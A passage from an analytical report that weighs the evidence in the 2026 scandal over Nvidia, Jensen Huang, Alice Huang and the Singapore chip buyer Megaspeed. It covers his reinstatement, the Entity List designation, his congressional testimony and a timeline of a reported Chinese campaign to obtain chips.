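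But this does not prove smuggling. Nvidia also made the H800 for China, which had the same speed on this measure but slower links between chips, and could lawfully sell it there until the autumn of 2023. The leases for most of the equipment date from May to December 2024, after lawful sales ended, but a company can buy a server long before it borrows against it.

### Reinstatement and the blacklist

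Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang after talks with him and "input" from senior government officials, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). The directors had rejected his offer to return less than a week earlier. Trump publicly called for the reinstatement the night before the decision and took credit for it afterwards. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he said, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026).

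Trump said that the attorney general, Todd Blanche, had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang and that his return raised no national security concerns. This is some evidence about Jensen Huang's legal position but almost none about Alice Huang. A person can be the target of an intelligence operation without breaking any law. The assurance also came from a president who wanted Jensen Huang back and who, according to the Times, had earlier been wary of disrupting Nvidia's sales.

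On the same day, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six others in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, Fox Business). The listing covers everything subject to American export rules, and license applications face a presumption of denial.

The Commerce Department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule contains no finding that a diversion took place. After more than two years of inquiry, one might expect the department to have included such a finding if it had proof, although officials may have held the proof back for a criminal trial.

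### What is admitted, alleged and charged

Jensen Huang was chief executive again when two House committees questioned him for twelve hours on 1 December. He has admitted the relationship. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority reports in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) that he described "sporadic" contact with Alice Huang from late 2023 until a few months before the interview. By that account, he stayed in touch with her for about a year after Nvidia stopped selling to her company.

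The majority also reports that she had unmonitored access to his phone and computer at least once, in China, and that the devices held sensitive company information. Singapore held her passport from June 2025 to February 2026, so the access presumably happened before or after those months. The summary is a partisan document, and the committee did not publish the transcript with it.

Huang denies the rest. He told the committees that he had never given her confidential or sensitive information, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026). He also said that Nvidia had complied with export law and that he did not believe she was a spy, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). By the majority's account, he could not recall how many chips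 Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made or why it had stopped selling to the company.

He softened his position on smuggling in general. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He told the committees that he had seen reports of chip smuggling and did not deny it, but he would not say whether he stood by the earlier remark.

The allegation that Alice Huang worked for the ministry still comes from unnamed officials describing classified surveillance. The Times wrote that American officials had "concluded" she was an asset. Two weeks later Blanche said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about whether she was a spy. Both statements can be true, because an intelligence agency can reach a judgement on evidence that prosecutors would find too thin or could never show a jury. But the department's position means the American government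 has not publicly endorsed the claim.

Desmond Shum, who did business in China for more than two decades, doubts it. He thinks she was probably a commercial fixer who may also have served as a "white glove" (白手套), someone who holds assets or signs papers for a person who wants to stay hidden. He points to her record of complicated share deals, in which middlemen and layers of ownership separated the names on the documents from the people with the money. Buying billions of dollars' worth of chips through a little-known Singapore company looks to him like the same kind of work.

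Shum's account gives a good reason why someone with her background would run a company like Megaspeed, which weakens any argument that the company's strangeness points to the ministry. It does less to answer the spying claim, because Shum has not seen the surveillance and a fixer could also be an intelligence asset. An intelligence service would find a discreet broker with access to Nvidia's chief executive very useful.

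The FBI is investigating the relationship. Inquiries in Congress continue, as do the American and Singaporean investigations into Megaspeed. Trump has called on Nvidia to finish its internal review of compliance with the export controls.

No prosecutor has announced charges against Alice Huang, Jensen Huang, Nvidia or Megaspeed. The nearest criminal case, Singapore's against Li Ming, concerns other companies.

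### The campaign's start beside the scandal

The timeline puts the officials' claim about the campaign among the other dates.

| Date | Event | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between October 2022 and November 2024 | The ministry's chip campaign begins | Unnamed officials, who said "at least two years" |
| 2023 | Alice Huang joins the company that becomes Megaspeed | Press accounts |
| Late 2023 | Her contact with Jensen Huang begins | His testimony, as House Republicans summarise it |
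| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens its Megaspeed inquiry, and Taiwan starts monitoring her | Joint US statement; the Times |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed | Joint US statement |
| October 2025 | The press reports claims that Megaspeed ships chips to China | Associated Press |
| 29 October 2026 | The Times reports that US officials consider her an asset | People briefed on surveillance |
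| 6 November 2026 | The Times reports that the ministry recruited her | US officials |
| 12 November 2026 | Jensen Huang resigns | Nvidia |
| 21 November 2026 | The Times reports the ministry's campaign | Serving and former officials |
| 23 November 2026 | Nvidia reinstates him, and Washington blacklists Megaspeed | Nvidia; Commerce Department |
| No public date | The ministry's alleged recruitment of Alice Huang | US officials |

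The officials' account implies that the campaign began about 23 months or more before the first Times report on Alice Huang, and at least eleven months before the press took much notice of Megaspeed. If the officials are right, the ministry did not start seeking chips in response to the scandal.

Megaspeed itself is a different case, because it began in 2023, within the period when the campaign could have started. If the campaign began in late 2022, it came before Megaspeed, and the ministry could have encouraged people it trusted to set up a buyer abroad. If it began in the autumn of 2024, Megaspeed had already spent a year or more building up nearly $3 billion in assets. The ministry would have found a working supply route run by a well-connected woman, and might have approached her.

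The second possibility fits the Financial Times's account of Chinese clients looking for a way around the Inspur listing, and it would have required less planning by the ministry, but it is still only a guess. If an official gave even the year of her recruitment, that would do more to settle the question than anything now public.

The Times reported that Taiwan began monitoring Alice Huang in 2024 after guidance from the United States. Commerce opened its inquiry the same year. The officials may date the campaign from about then because that is when they began watching her. If so, the evidence for the campaign and for the case against her would come partly from the same surveillance, and neither could independently confirm the other.

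In CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology policy at Georgetown University, wrote that the Nvidia allegations and suspicions of Chinese influence on American protests against data centres were not evidence of a coordinated Chinese campaign. They were right about the scandal taken alone, because one recruited executive would not amount to a campaign. Ten days later the Times published officials' claims of a Chinese campaign to obtain chips, but those claims do not depend on the scandal.

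No one has yet shown that Alice Huang took part in the team's work, and only the Taiwanese reports of 10 November place her in a chip group under Chen. She could have been an asset of a provincial bureau that never dealt with Chen's team, or an informant valued for her access to Jensen Huang rather than her servers.
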